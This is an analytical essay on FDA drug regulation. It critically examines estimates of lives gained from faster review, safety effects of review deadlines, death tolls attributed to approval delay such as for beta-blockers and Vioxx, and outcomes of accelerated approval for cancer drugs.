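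Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt, Adrian Gottschalk and Matthew Strobeck made the best-known estimate of the effects of faster drug review. According to *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2006), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of their work, earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that at most about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the faster system and later withdrew for safety reasons.

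The life-years are an "equivalent" because Philipson and his colleagues calculated them from economic gains rather than by counting patients who lived longer. They used drug sales to estimate that faster approval had earned producers an extra $11 billion to $13 billion. Consumers gained $5 billion to $19 billion, the difference between what the drugs were worth to them and what they paid. The economists then converted the combined gain of $18 billion to $31 billion into life-years, at an implied rate of $100,000 per life-year.

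The next table applies that rate to the consumers' gain alone.

| Gain or loss | Value | Life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to producers and consumers | $18–31 billion | 180,000–310,000 |
| Gain to consumers only | $5–19 billion | 50,000–190,000 |
| Upper limit on loss from withdrawn drugs | – | 56,000 |

Company profits make up a large part of the headline gain. They have economic value, but they are not extra years of life for patients. Without them, the low end of the estimated gain is slightly below the upper limit on losses. Valuing a life-year at $200,000 instead of $100,000 also halves the number of life-years calculated from the same sales, so placing a higher value on life makes the health benefit look smaller.

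Sales are also a poor measure of health, as they were in Peltzman's study. A useless drug that sold well would count as a gain, and so would a harmful one until its maker withdrew it. Sales reflect a drug's value only if buyers know what it does, which is what trials are meant to find out. A measure based on deaths or disability would avoid this problem, but researchers would need to know how much each drug improved survival.

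Other features of the estimate make the benefit look too small. Philipson and his colleagues counted only American sales, although sales of the same drugs abroad are typically 75 to 100 per cent as large. Patients elsewhere may also have benefited if faster American approval led to earlier launches in their countries. The 56,000 figure was deliberately extreme, but it left out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. The gains from faster review probably exceeded the losses, but the headline ratio of at least three to one is much less certain.

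It is also unclear how much of the speed came from the fees. In the same year, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which let it approve some drugs for serious diseases based on surrogate evidence. In 2003, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that larger review staffs had shortened approval times, whether fees or taxes paid for them. If so, Congress could have achieved the same speed by using taxes to hire reviewers, without charging fees to the companies whose drugs the FDA judges.

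NBER's summary comments that no drug would win FDA approval with evidence as weak as that for the agency's own policies.

### Whether faster review let through more dangerous drugs

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the FDA had begun to approve many drugs in the last weeks before user-fee deadlines. These drugs later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The original paper estimated that their odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 27.8.

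FDA staff then challenged the data. Carpenter and his colleagues published a correction but maintained that the pattern was real, so the original figures do not reliably show the size of the effect. In a larger 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more withdrawals and serious warnings among drugs approved just before deadlines. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, treats this as a possible link between deadlines and the quality of decisions.

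In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson found more reports of serious side effects for drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang studied similar reports in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008) but found no such effect after adjusting for how widely patients used each drug and for other differences between drugs.

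In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues helped explain the conflict. They followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety alerts. About a third of the drugs, 71, had at least one. Drugs approved close to a deadline had these events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of drugs reviewed more slowly.

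Fast approvals and approvals near a deadline tend to involve different kinds of cases. A reviewer with a clear case can finish months early, while one with a difficult case may still be arguing with colleagues when time runs out. Fast approvals may therefore look safer simply because the FDA moves quickly when it has few doubts. Comparing the two groups doesn't show what would happen if reviewers had to decide every case in 200 days.

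Drugs approved just after a deadline would make a better comparison. They should have at least as many problems as drugs approved just before it if difficult cases explain the pattern, and fewer if the deadline makes reviewers careless. But the FDA meets nearly all its deadlines, so there are few such drugs to study.

The choice of outcome also affects the results. The studies by Olson and by Grabowski and Wang used reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA. A drug can have many reports because it is dangerous, because millions of people take it or because it is new and doctors are watching for trouble. Researchers therefore need to adjust for how widely a drug is used and how new it is, and they can reasonably disagree about which adjustments to use. Withdrawals are clearer but rare. Downing and colleagues found only three among 222 drugs, so a few errors in the data can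 change the result. Boxed warnings are more common, but a warning may prevent harm by telling doctors which patients should avoid the drug.

A longer review also gives reviewers only a limited ability to find harm. They can reanalyse the company's data and notice something it missed, but ten more months of review do not add any patients to a trial, so an injury that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably still go unseen.

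Slow review could reveal such injuries if patients in other countries were already taking the drug. During the drug lag, American reviewers could wait to see what happened in Britain. In later work on the lag, Olson found that drugs Americans received after patients abroad tended to have fewer reports of serious side effects. Reviewers lose this foreign evidence when Americans get a drug first. The number of people harmed worldwide may not change much, since somebody has to take a new drug first, but more of them will be Americans.

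The studies give regulators more reason to worry about rushed decisions at a deadline than about speed itself. Hiring more reviewers would let the FDA work faster without rushing, but tighter deadlines with the same staff could lead to more mistakes. None of the safety studies gives a number of lives lost to compare with the value of earlier access, because a withdrawal or a warning can follow one death or thousands.

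### Staff cuts and new fast lanes since 2025

The FDA has recently lost staff while promising to move faster. In April 2025 it cut about 3,500 jobs, more than one in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. The division that answered drug safety questions from doctors and the public lost at least three-quarters of its people. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency was still rebuilding in November 2026, with more than 1,000 open jobs. It has also lacked a permanent head since Marty Makary left in May 2026. Some analysts expected this to last for the rest of President Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 1 December 2026).

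In the simple queue described earlier, a team that was busy 80 per cent of the time and lost a sixth of its staff would be busy 96 per cent of the time. If a review took a month of work before the cuts, the average time to a decision would rise from 5 months to 30. The FDA as a whole does not work like that team, because many of the people it lost did not review drugs and managers can move others to urgent cases.

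No clear slowdown has yet appeared in the number of approvals. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* counts 46 new drugs approved in 2025, compared with about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024, and attributes the fall to problems linked to the new administration. But chance alone would often move a total of 50 by seven or so, and most of the drugs approved in 2025 had entered review before the cuts. The FDA's good record on deadlines for fiscal 2024 applications is equally uninformative, because many of those decisions came before the cuts. Effects on safety monitoring would take longer to see and might look like an improvement at first, since an agency with fewer people looking for side effects may issue fewer warnings.

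The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* describes a scheme, announced in June 2025, that aims to review some drugs in one to two months. Companies that receive a voucher can submit their application in parts and talk to reviewers more often. A panel that includes senior officials then discusses the reviewers' recommendation. The legal standards for approval are the same as for any other drug.

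*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. It also cites a Reuters report that the agency had shelved the programme and awarded no vouchers since Makary left. The health department says the pilot is continuing.

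Eight months is a large saving, but how much it helps patients depends on the drug. One of the 12 was the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness. Another was a higher dose of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug already on sale. The FDA could also award vouchers for making drugs in the United States or selling them more cheaply. Those may be good aims, but an agency trying to minimise the harm from delay would choose drugs by how much health each month of reviewers' time could save.

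There was a strong case for reviewing daraxonrasib quickly, because it treats pancreatic cancer that has spread. The drug held a voucher, but the FDA approved it about as fast as it typically approves breakthrough cancer drugs under its existing rules. The voucher may therefore have saved little time in the case where patients most urgently needed a quick decision.

Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one-to-two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*. In a June 2026 letter on the website of the consumer group CSPI (2026), critics argued that the timeline endangered consumers and that the choice of drugs had become political. No one can yet test the safety claim. In Downing and colleagues' study, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was just over four years.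 At the rate they found, about four of the 12 voucher drugs would eventually have a safety event even if the fast review had done no harm. Researchers would need many more drugs to tell whether it had.

A newer programme covers an earlier stage of drug development. In July 2026, the health department published Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up clinical research. Under this plan, the FDA (2026) opened a pilot in September for companies preparing their first trial of a drug in people. Before such a trial, the company must send the FDA laboratory results, manufacturing details and a trial plan. The agency then has 30 days to object.

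Preparation takes much longer than those 30 days. Nguyen reports in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* that, on average, more than a year passes between a company's first formal meeting with the FDA about the trial and its final submission. In the pilot, outside experts from universities, hospital networks or research firms help companies decide what evidence they need. The FDA (2026) hopes this will produce requirements that fit the risk of an early trial. The agency also reviews each part of the submission as it arrives, so that the company can fix problems before the 30 days begin.

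Applications closed on 30 October 2026, and there are no results yet. If the pilot halved a year of preparation, it would save six of the 117 months a drug takes on average to go from laboratory work to approval. The benefit could be larger for AI-designed drugs, because their makers could find out sooner which of their many candidates behave as predicted in people. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI clinical-trial company QuantHealth, called the plan a step in the right direction but said faster regulation would not make up for badly designed trials.

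## Death tolls attributed to regulatory delay

Critics of the FDA often estimate how many people died while waiting for a drug that later proved useful. Their figures run from a few thousand deaths for one drug to 102 million for all drugs since 1962.

The critics call these victims the invisible graveyard, though the idea is older than the phrase. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said he could find no case in which Congress had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. The lawyer Sam Kazman quoted him in 1990 in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. Kazman called the victims of delay politically "invisible", because they don't know which drugs the FDA is reviewing and hear only that their doctor can do nothing more. People with AIDS were the exception. They demonstrated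 at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, and Kazman credited their political organisation with getting them drugs sooner. By 2018 the economist Walter Williams was using "invisible graveyard" as an established term in a column for The Patriot Post.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives an example from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

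Most of the estimates use the same formula:

deaths from delay = lives the drug saves per year × years of delay

The formula can hold even if patients start taking the drug gradually after approval. Suppose a drug saves 200 lives in its first year on sale, 600 in its second and 1,000 in each later year. If approval comes a year later, each of these yearly figures also comes a year later, and from the end of the third year the total saved is 1,000 lives lower than it would have been. Kazman uses this argument to answer the objection that doctors are slow to take up new drugs. It works only if the date of approval determines when doctors start using the drug, and if the 1,000 is the number of lives the drug actually saves each year, not the number it could save if every suitable patient took it.

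### The main estimates

The best-known toll concerns beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and can prevent another heart attack in people who have survived one. According to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress*, Louis Lasagna, who directed a centre for research on drug development at Tufts University, estimated that a seven-year delay in approving them led to 119,000 American deaths. Williams reports that the FDA expected the first beta-blocker it approved for heart attack survivors to save up to 17,000 lives a year. Lasagna probably multiplied that figure by seven.

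Kazman made similar estimates for other drugs. Streptokinase dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks. About 700,000 Americans a year were hospitalized with a heart attack, 9 per cent of them died there, and streptokinase reduced those deaths by 18 per cent. That is about 11,000 lives saved a year, or 22,000 over a two-year review. Misoprostol prevents stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. Kazman multiplied 10,000 to 20,000 ulcer deaths a year by 94 per cent effectiveness and nine and a half months of review to get 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. But the 94 per cent was a reduction in ulcers, and Kazman assumed deaths would fall by as much.

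Both figures also assume that every suitable patient would take the drug. Kazman admitted they were inexact and invited the FDA to publish better ones. Frank Young, then head of the agency, told him in 1989 that such a calculation was possible but that others should do it.

Some of these tolls have grown as others repeated them. Econlib (2017) gives a toll of 20,000 to 50,000 for misoprostol by treating Kazman's figure, which covers the whole review, as a yearly one and applying it to each year since other countries approved the drug. For interleukin-2, a treatment for kidney cancer, the Cato Institute cites the 25,000 Americans who died of the disease during the three and a half years of review. According to The Patriot Post (2011), Kazman assumed that the drug would have helped a tenth of such patients and estimated 3,000 deaths.

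In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), the policy consultant Dale Gieringer estimated the death toll from delay for all new drugs together. He looked at the fall in American death rates from eleven diseases between 1950 and 1977 and asked medical experts how much of it new drugs had caused. The result was 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the period, or 100,000 to 204,000 lives saved a year in a population of about 200 million. Delaying every drug by a year would have lost that many lives over the 27 years, or 37,000 to 76,000 per decade. Gieringer's final range, 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, allows for reviews of 8 to 19 months and for leaving out tuberculosis drugs, which date from the 1940s.

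More than 70 per cent of the lives in this total come from lower death rates from high blood pressure and stroke. In the early 1960s, only 12 per cent of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control. The share reached 45 per cent or more after a national education campaign in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the first of the drugs went on sale. Gieringer acknowledged that earlier approval would not necessarily have brought the campaign forward, though he suspected that FDA limits on labels and advertising had also slowed doctors down. He also acknowledged that drugs approved before 1962, when reviews were short, had saved most of the lives.

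Gieringer compared the toll with the harm that strict American rules had prevented, which he estimated from drug disasters in countries with looser rules. He put this harm at 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 at worst, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*. These casualties include disabilities as well as deaths, while the toll of delay includes only deaths. The comparison also counts the FDA's entire review time as delay, but counts only the safety it added beyond foreign regulators, which also reviewed drugs. Correcting this changes little, because government auditors found that approval took 6 to 18 months less in four of the five foreign countries they studied than in the United States. Using that difference as the delay gives 16,000 to 114,000 deaths per decade.

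### Trillions of dollars and 102 million deaths

In *Cost of Caution*, Sun and Philipson (2010) calculated in dollars how much patients would have gained if three treatments had arrived sooner. Tomas Philipson also worked on the best-known estimate of the life-years gained from user fees.

| Treatment | Value of access one year earlier | Value of access three years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Combination therapy for HIV | $19 billion | $53 billion |
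| Trastuzumab for breast cancer | $8 billion | $22 billion |
| Rituximab for lymphoma | $0.31 billion | $0.85 billion |

Sun and Philipson chose these treatments because they were successes. Even among them, a year's earlier access to the HIV drugs is worth about sixty times as much as a year's earlier access to rituximab, so famous drugs are a poor guide to the average drug. The FDA reviewed AZT, the first HIV drug, in 107 days. If it reviewed the later ones as quickly, a year's earlier access to them would have had to come from shorter trials.

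Philipson (2026), in *The FDA’s New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, extended the idea to all FDA-approved drugs and medical devices. He values cutting development by one year at about $10 trillion and by six years at $49 trillion. The Daily Signal's *The Trump Administration’s Best Healthcare Idea Isn’t the One Getting Attention* (2026) gives a wider range for his report, from $4 trillion to $61 trillion. Philipson assumes that patients gain about 15 times what they pay for a medical product. Dividing $10 trillion by 15 gives about $670 billion, roughly what Americans spend on drugs and devices in a year. The estimate is therefore close to a year's sales multiplied by 15, and like the user-fee estimate, it depends on sales being a good guide to health.

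Unleash Prosperity, the report's publisher, claims in *Hooray FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* that faster approval could save Americans hundreds of millions of years of life. At the user-fee study's rate of $100,000 per life-year, $10 trillion is 100 million life-years, or about three and a half months for every American. But American life expectancy has risen by only about two months a year since 1950, including gains from safer roads and less smoking. Delaying drugs and devices by a year should not reduce life expectancy more than delaying all progress by a year. Either much of the $10 trillion comes from better health and from people not yet born, or the estimate is too high.

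An even larger figure circulates online: 102 million deaths worldwide between 1962 and 2024, with a margin of error from 37 million to 214 million. It assumes that patients wait an average of 8.2 years between the end of safety testing and approval. For the figure to be right, the drugs would now have to prevent about 12 million deaths a year (102 million divided by 8.2), or about a fifth of all deaths in the world. They would also have had to reach patients everywhere as soon as safety testing ended. Many people in poor countries wait years for drugs that the FDA has already approved, because they cannot afford them or have no clinic nearby. The same calculation adds 416 million future deaths by assuming that the lag has postponed the eradication of disease by 8.2 years.

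### Failed drugs, trial time and unknown inventions

All these estimates count only drugs that worked. That is reasonable for measuring the harm from delay, because patients lose nothing by waiting for a useless drug, but it makes the estimates misleading as an argument for dropping the trials that showed which drugs worked. At the usual success rates of about 40 per cent in Phase 2 and 58 per cent in Phase 3, only about 23 of every 100 drugs released after Phase 1 would have passed both. Patients would get those 23 several years sooner, but they would also get the other 77, and nobody would know which drugs belonged to which group.

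Some critics think doctors could judge for themselves whether a drug works. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* points to off-label prescribing, the use of an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. Most hospital patients receive a drug off-label, and a standard reference book listed new uses an average of two and a half years before the FDA recognised them. Doctors learn from each other and from published research, but the ineffective drugs sold before 1962 showed how unreliable that learning can be.

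The delay counted in the larger estimates is also mostly trial time. In Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, Philipson says that getting through the FDA takes about a decade and that effectiveness trials take up most of it. The Daily Signal says the proposal would cut "FDA review timelines" by one to six years, although the agency usually reviews a finished application in about a year. Phases 2 and 3 and the review add up to 69 months on Sertkaya and Berger's figures, so abolishing all three would save less than six years.

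The FDA's requirements lengthen trials, but Kazman accepted that companies would do much of the required testing anyway. Philipson's proposals include faster trial designs, clearer guidance for each disease and more use of AI in reviews. These could plausibly save a year, so the $10 trillion figure is easier to defend than the $49 trillion one.

Shorter trials can also make drugs less useful, because doctors learn from trials which patients to treat, when and at what dose. If a drug stays in use for twenty years, a year's head start adds 5 per cent to its total benefit. That gain would disappear if doctors used the drug 5 per cent less effectively because of the shorter trial. Philipson's multiple of 15 comes from products that went through the existing tests, and it might be lower for products that had not.

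The simple formula understates the toll in one respect, because it omits drugs that companies never developed, such as treatments for rare diseases. Counting these drugs as zero is clearly wrong, but any other number is a forecast, and small changes in a forecast can add trillions of dollars. Philipson (2026), in *Medical Innovation Report*, projects $167.5 trillion in value from American medical innovation over 30 years, which has to include treatments nobody has invented yet.

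### Beta-blockers, step by step

Beta-blockers are a better test of the method because the drugs, trials and dates are known. On 2 November 1981 the Wall Street Journal ran an editorial about them titled "100,000 Killed", and the head of the FDA replied in a letter to the paper. That month the agency approved timolol for people who had survived a heart attack.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967–68 | Propranolol, the first beta-blocker in the United States, goes on sale |
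| 1974 | Early clinical evidence suggests that beta-blockers prevent second heart attacks |
| 1978 | The FDA approves timolol as eye drops for glaucoma |
| April 1981 | A Norwegian trial reports that timolol reduced deaths after a heart attack by 39 per cent |
| Autumn 1981 | Researchers stop an American trial of propranolol early because it is saving lives |
| November 1981 | The FDA approves timolol for heart-attack survivors |

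In November 1981, timolol became the first beta-blocker that the FDA had approved for preventing another heart attack. American doctors could already prescribe other beta-blockers, including metoprolol, approved in 1978, and nadolol, approved in 1979.

The figure of 17,000 lives a year is hard to reconcile with the trials. Time's *Hope after heart attacks* reported that about 350,000 Americans a year survived a heart attack and that about 10 per cent of them, or 35,000, died within a year. A drug would have to prevent nearly half of those deaths to save 17,000 people. The 39 per cent reduction in deaths in the Norwegian trial would save about 13,800 if every survivor took timolol, and the 25 per cent reduction in the American trial would save about 8,750, but many survivors could not take a beta-blocker. Counting deaths in later years would raise these numbers, but the institute that ran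 the American trial estimated at least 6,500 lives saved a year, and Gieringer cites an FDA range of 6,500 to 10,000. Over seven years, that range gives 45,500 to 70,000 deaths instead of 119,000.

The choice of starting date matters much more. Gieringer puts the delay at seven years counting from the early evidence of 1974, or seven months counting from the Norwegian report. The later starting date gives a toll of 3,800 to 5,800 deaths.

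Wardell, who measured the drug lag, argued for the earlier date. In 1978 he wrote that the beta-blocker practolol could be saving 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA had held back new beta-blockers because some appeared to cause tumours in animals, and Wardell complained that American researchers had spent about seven years re-examining questions that others had already answered. Practolol also turned out to be dangerous. By 1975, British patients had made about 1,000 injury claims, about 100 of them for severe injuries. Saving 10,000 lives a year would far outweigh even several times as many injuries in the larger American population. Wardell's case therefore depends on whether practolol would have saved that many, which was uncertain in 1978.

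A more permissive FDA probably would not have settled the question much sooner, either. European doctors used beta-blockers widely in the mid-1970s, yet the Norwegian trial's results did not come out until 1981. The American trial tested propranolol, which was already on sale, so the researchers did not have to wait for the FDA to approve a new drug. Much of the loss of life before 1981 came from how long it took researchers to find out that the drugs worked.

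Doctors were then slow to use them. *Beta Blocker Use After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Kezerashvili, Marzo and De Leon, 2012) describes an international trial from the 1980s in which only 25 to 35 per cent of patients left hospital on a beta-blocker. In a study of older patients in New Jersey, only 21 per cent of the 3,737 eligible patients received one, according to the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (1997). They were almost three times as likely to get a new prescription for a calcium channel blocker, a different kind of heart drug, as for a beta-blocker. Patients who got a calcium channel blocker instead of a beta-blocker had twice the risk of death.

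By 2000, American patients were getting about 55 per cent of the possible benefit from beta-blockers, according to research by Kathryn Phillips and colleagues, described in UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000). Phillips blamed heavy marketing of calcium channel blockers and exaggerated fears of side effects. The team calculated that treating nearly all current heart attack survivors would prevent more than 4,000 deaths over 20 years. Underuse in this one group was therefore causing about as many deaths as the seven-month review would have caused if every suitable patient had been waiting for the drug.

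Kazman's reply about slow uptake applies only partly here. Marketing and rumours about side effects influenced doctors in the 1990s, and approving timolol seven months earlier would hardly have changed either. A reasonable correction is to multiply the death toll by the share of the benefit that patients eventually got, between 21 and 55 per cent.

The last correction is for patients who could have taken propranolol instead. Gieringer admits in a footnote that nothing prevented doctors from prescribing it after a heart attack, but says they are usually reluctant to use drugs for unapproved purposes. Companies also could not advertise such uses. The final row of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that half of the patients who would have taken timolol could have taken another beta-blocker.

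| Assumption | Estimated deaths from delay |
|---|---|
| 17,000 lives a year for seven years | 119,000 |
| 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year for seven years | 45,500–70,000 |
| The same, but only for the seven months after the Norwegian report | 3,800–5,800 |
| 21 to 55 per cent of the possible benefit reaches patients | 800–3,200 |
| Half of those patients could have had another beta-blocker | 400–1,600 |

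Some of the seven months was also necessary. If a careful check of the data needed three months, the avoidable toll would be about 230 to 900 deaths. That is still serious for one slow decision, but it is less than 1 per cent of Lasagna's figure.

The estimated death toll is higher if one blames the FDA for the lateness of the trials. On the table's final assumptions, each year that the agency delayed the decisive evidence would add about 700 to 2,750 deaths, so three years would add about 2,000 to 8,000. A delay of the full seven years would bring the total to at most about 21,000.

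Later research showed how much the benefit depends on the patient and the timing. In one reanalysis of the American trial, described by Kezerashvili and colleagues, propranolol cut deaths by 43 per cent among high-risk patients but gave no long-term benefit to the low-risk patients, who made up about 88 per cent of the trial. In a trial of 45,852 people, metoprolol injected within a day of a suspected heart attack prevented some deaths from abnormal heart rhythms but increased deaths from heart failure and shock, and saved no lives overall. Doctors who had adopted beta-blockers in 1974 without such trials could easily have given them to the wrong patients or too early.

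The benefit of beta-blockers also shrank as other treatments improved. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* reports that the drugs reduced deaths in trials from before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries, but not in later trials. *Beta-blocker therapy after myocardial infarction* (Cataldo-Miranda, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit today as unclear for patients whose hearts still pump fairly well. These findings do not change the toll for 1981, but they undermine estimates that multiply a drug's early benefit by decades of future use.

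### Tolls of hasty approval

Death tolls attributed to approving unsafe drugs need the same checks. Public Citizen cites reports that seven drugs approved since 1993 and later withdrawn may have contributed to 1,002 deaths. Doctors report fewer than 10 per cent of side effects to the FDA, so the true number could be much higher. It could also be lower, because some of these patients would have died without the drug.

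The largest modelled toll is for the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in September 2004. Two months later David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told the US Senate that the drug had caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Graham thought 30 to 40 per cent of the victims had died, or 26,000 to 56,000 people. The method resembles the delay formula in that it multiplies the added risk by the number of people taking the drug and the time they took it.

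Here too the first input, the added risk, is uncertain. Graham took it from two of Merck's trials. He had earlier used the medical records of patients in California to estimate about 28,000 cases, which would mean 8,000 to 11,000 deaths at the same death rate.

The death toll attributed to delay over Vioxx depends on the starting date as much as it did for beta-blockers. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, without a clear increase in heart attacks. In March 2000 a trial of some 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. In September 2004 a trial against placebo finally showed clearly that Vioxx was to blame, and Merck withdrew it within days.

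If the first trial was convincing, most of the deaths can be blamed on the four and a half years it took to act, but if the evidence became convincing only in 2004, most were unavoidable once the drug was on sale. Either way, the speed of the FDA's original review deserves little blame, since six more months with the same 5,000 patients would probably not have revealed the danger. The FDA could have prevented nearly all the harm by waiting ten months for the larger trial and then refusing the drug.

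Graham's figures also don't account for what Vioxx patients would have taken instead. Some other painkillers raise the risk of heart attacks too, and Vioxx caused about half as many serious stomach problems as naproxen. If a tenth of the people at risk of dying from painkiller ulcers had switched to Vioxx and halved their risk, it would have prevented about 2,700 to 5,300 deaths while it was on sale, based on the 10,000 to 20,000 ulcer deaths a year that Kazman used for misoprostol. That would offset a large part of Graham's lower estimate but only a small part of the higher one. Even after these corrections, Vioxx probably killed more people than the seven-month wait for timolol.

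Other hasty approvals are easier to judge. The FDA approved the blood-pressure drug Posicor in June 1997 despite 143 sudden deaths in a trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POSICOR*. Sudden deaths are common among people with heart disease, so not all 143 can be attributed to the drug. But Posicor had not been shown to save lives, and scores of other blood-pressure drugs were already on sale, so patients would have lost very little if the FDA had waited for clearer evidence.

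## What became of drugs approved early on limited evidence

Since 1992 the FDA has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases before showing that patients live longer or feel better. Under this route, called accelerated approval, the company runs the trial meant to settle that question while the drug is on sale. Some of these drugs have saved lives, while others have done nothing or caused harm.

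### From surrogate to confirmation

Accelerated approval began as a response to the AIDS crisis, when people with HIV were dying while companies ran the effectiveness trials that the 1962 law required. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes how it works. A company tests its drug in patients with a serious disease and few other options, and measures a surrogate endpoint, such as whether tumours shrink. The FDA can approve the drug if the effect on the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, or the company never finishes it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

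Some surrogates need no such follow-up. The FDA accepts lower LDL cholesterol as good evidence that a drug will prevent heart attacks, so a cholesterol drug can win regular approval on that measurement. Accelerated approval is for surrogates with weaker evidence that they predict a benefit to patients.

The surrogate proved reliable for the early HIV drugs, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues count among the revolutionary treatments that patients received sooner because of the programme. The FDA later extended the programme to other diseases, especially cancer, where the usual surrogate is the share of patients whose tumours respond to the drug, according to Pharmacy Times (2025).

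Companies have often been late with the promised trials. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. Later that year Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way at the time of approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Companies must now report on their trials' progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

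The new law's faster procedure seems to help when a company resists withdrawal, which has happened only three times. The FDA took 11 months to withdraw Avastin as a breast cancer treatment and 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, under the old procedure. It took seven months to withdraw the blood cancer drug Pepaxto under the new procedure.

### What cancer patients gained

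*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Each approval was for one drug against one kind of cancer. In confirmatory trials, the drug improved survival or quality of life in 20 of the 46 cases and did not in 19. The other seven had no results yet.

The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine conversions were for drugs that had shown neither benefit. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions among drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. The FDA based 19 on longer survival and 28 on surrogate measures, mostly the time before a patient's cancer got worse. It granted the remaining conversion despite a negative trial.

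Supporters of the programme objected to headlines saying that most of these drugs do not work. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* points out that failing to show longer survival is not the same as showing that a drug has no benefit. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which hides some of its effect. Companies also tend to run confirmatory trials in less ill patients, in whom a survival difference takes longer to appear. These are good reasons not to count all 19 drugs as useless. But testing healthier patients also weakens the evidence from successful trials, because a trial in early disease may not show whether the drug helped the sicker people who took it first.

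A count of drugs also treats one that a few hundred people took the same as one that helped tens of thousands. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated the life-years gained by patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They studied 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020. Insurance claims told them roughly how many people had taken each drug before its approval was converted or withdrawn, or before the end of 2020. They then took survival figures from trials and assumed that patients die at a constant rate:

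share still alive after t months = 0.5^(t / median survival)

They drew this curve for patients on the new drug and for those on the older treatment, and counted the area between the two curves as life-years gained. The total gain was 76,164 life-years among 178,708 patients. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, accounted for 68 per cent of that gain. About 48 per cent of the patients took a drug for a use in which trials had found no survival benefit.

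The method counts survival gains that might be due to chance, and it leaves out harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew. On the other hand, Naci and colleagues stopped counting at the end of 2022, so they missed later gains. If a drug raises median survival from 12 months to 18, the average patient on their curve gains 8.7 months in all, but they would count only 2.7 of those months for a patient who started treatment at the end of 2020.

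Other researchers have reached much larger totals. The best known is 263,000 life-years, from *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, a study funded by the drug company Johnson & Johnson. The same model gives 148,000 to 368,000 under other assumptions. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology* estimates nearly 160,000 life-years for breast cancer alone. The last column below shows life-years per patient.

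| Estimate | Patients | Life-years gained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, all ages, 2006–2022 (Johnson & Johnson) | 911,000 | 263,000 | 3.5 months |
| All cancers, Medicare, 2012–2022 (Naci and colleagues) | 178,708 | 76,164 | 5.1 months |
| Breast cancer, all ages (*Clinical Benefits*) | 233,305 | almost 160,000 | 8 months |
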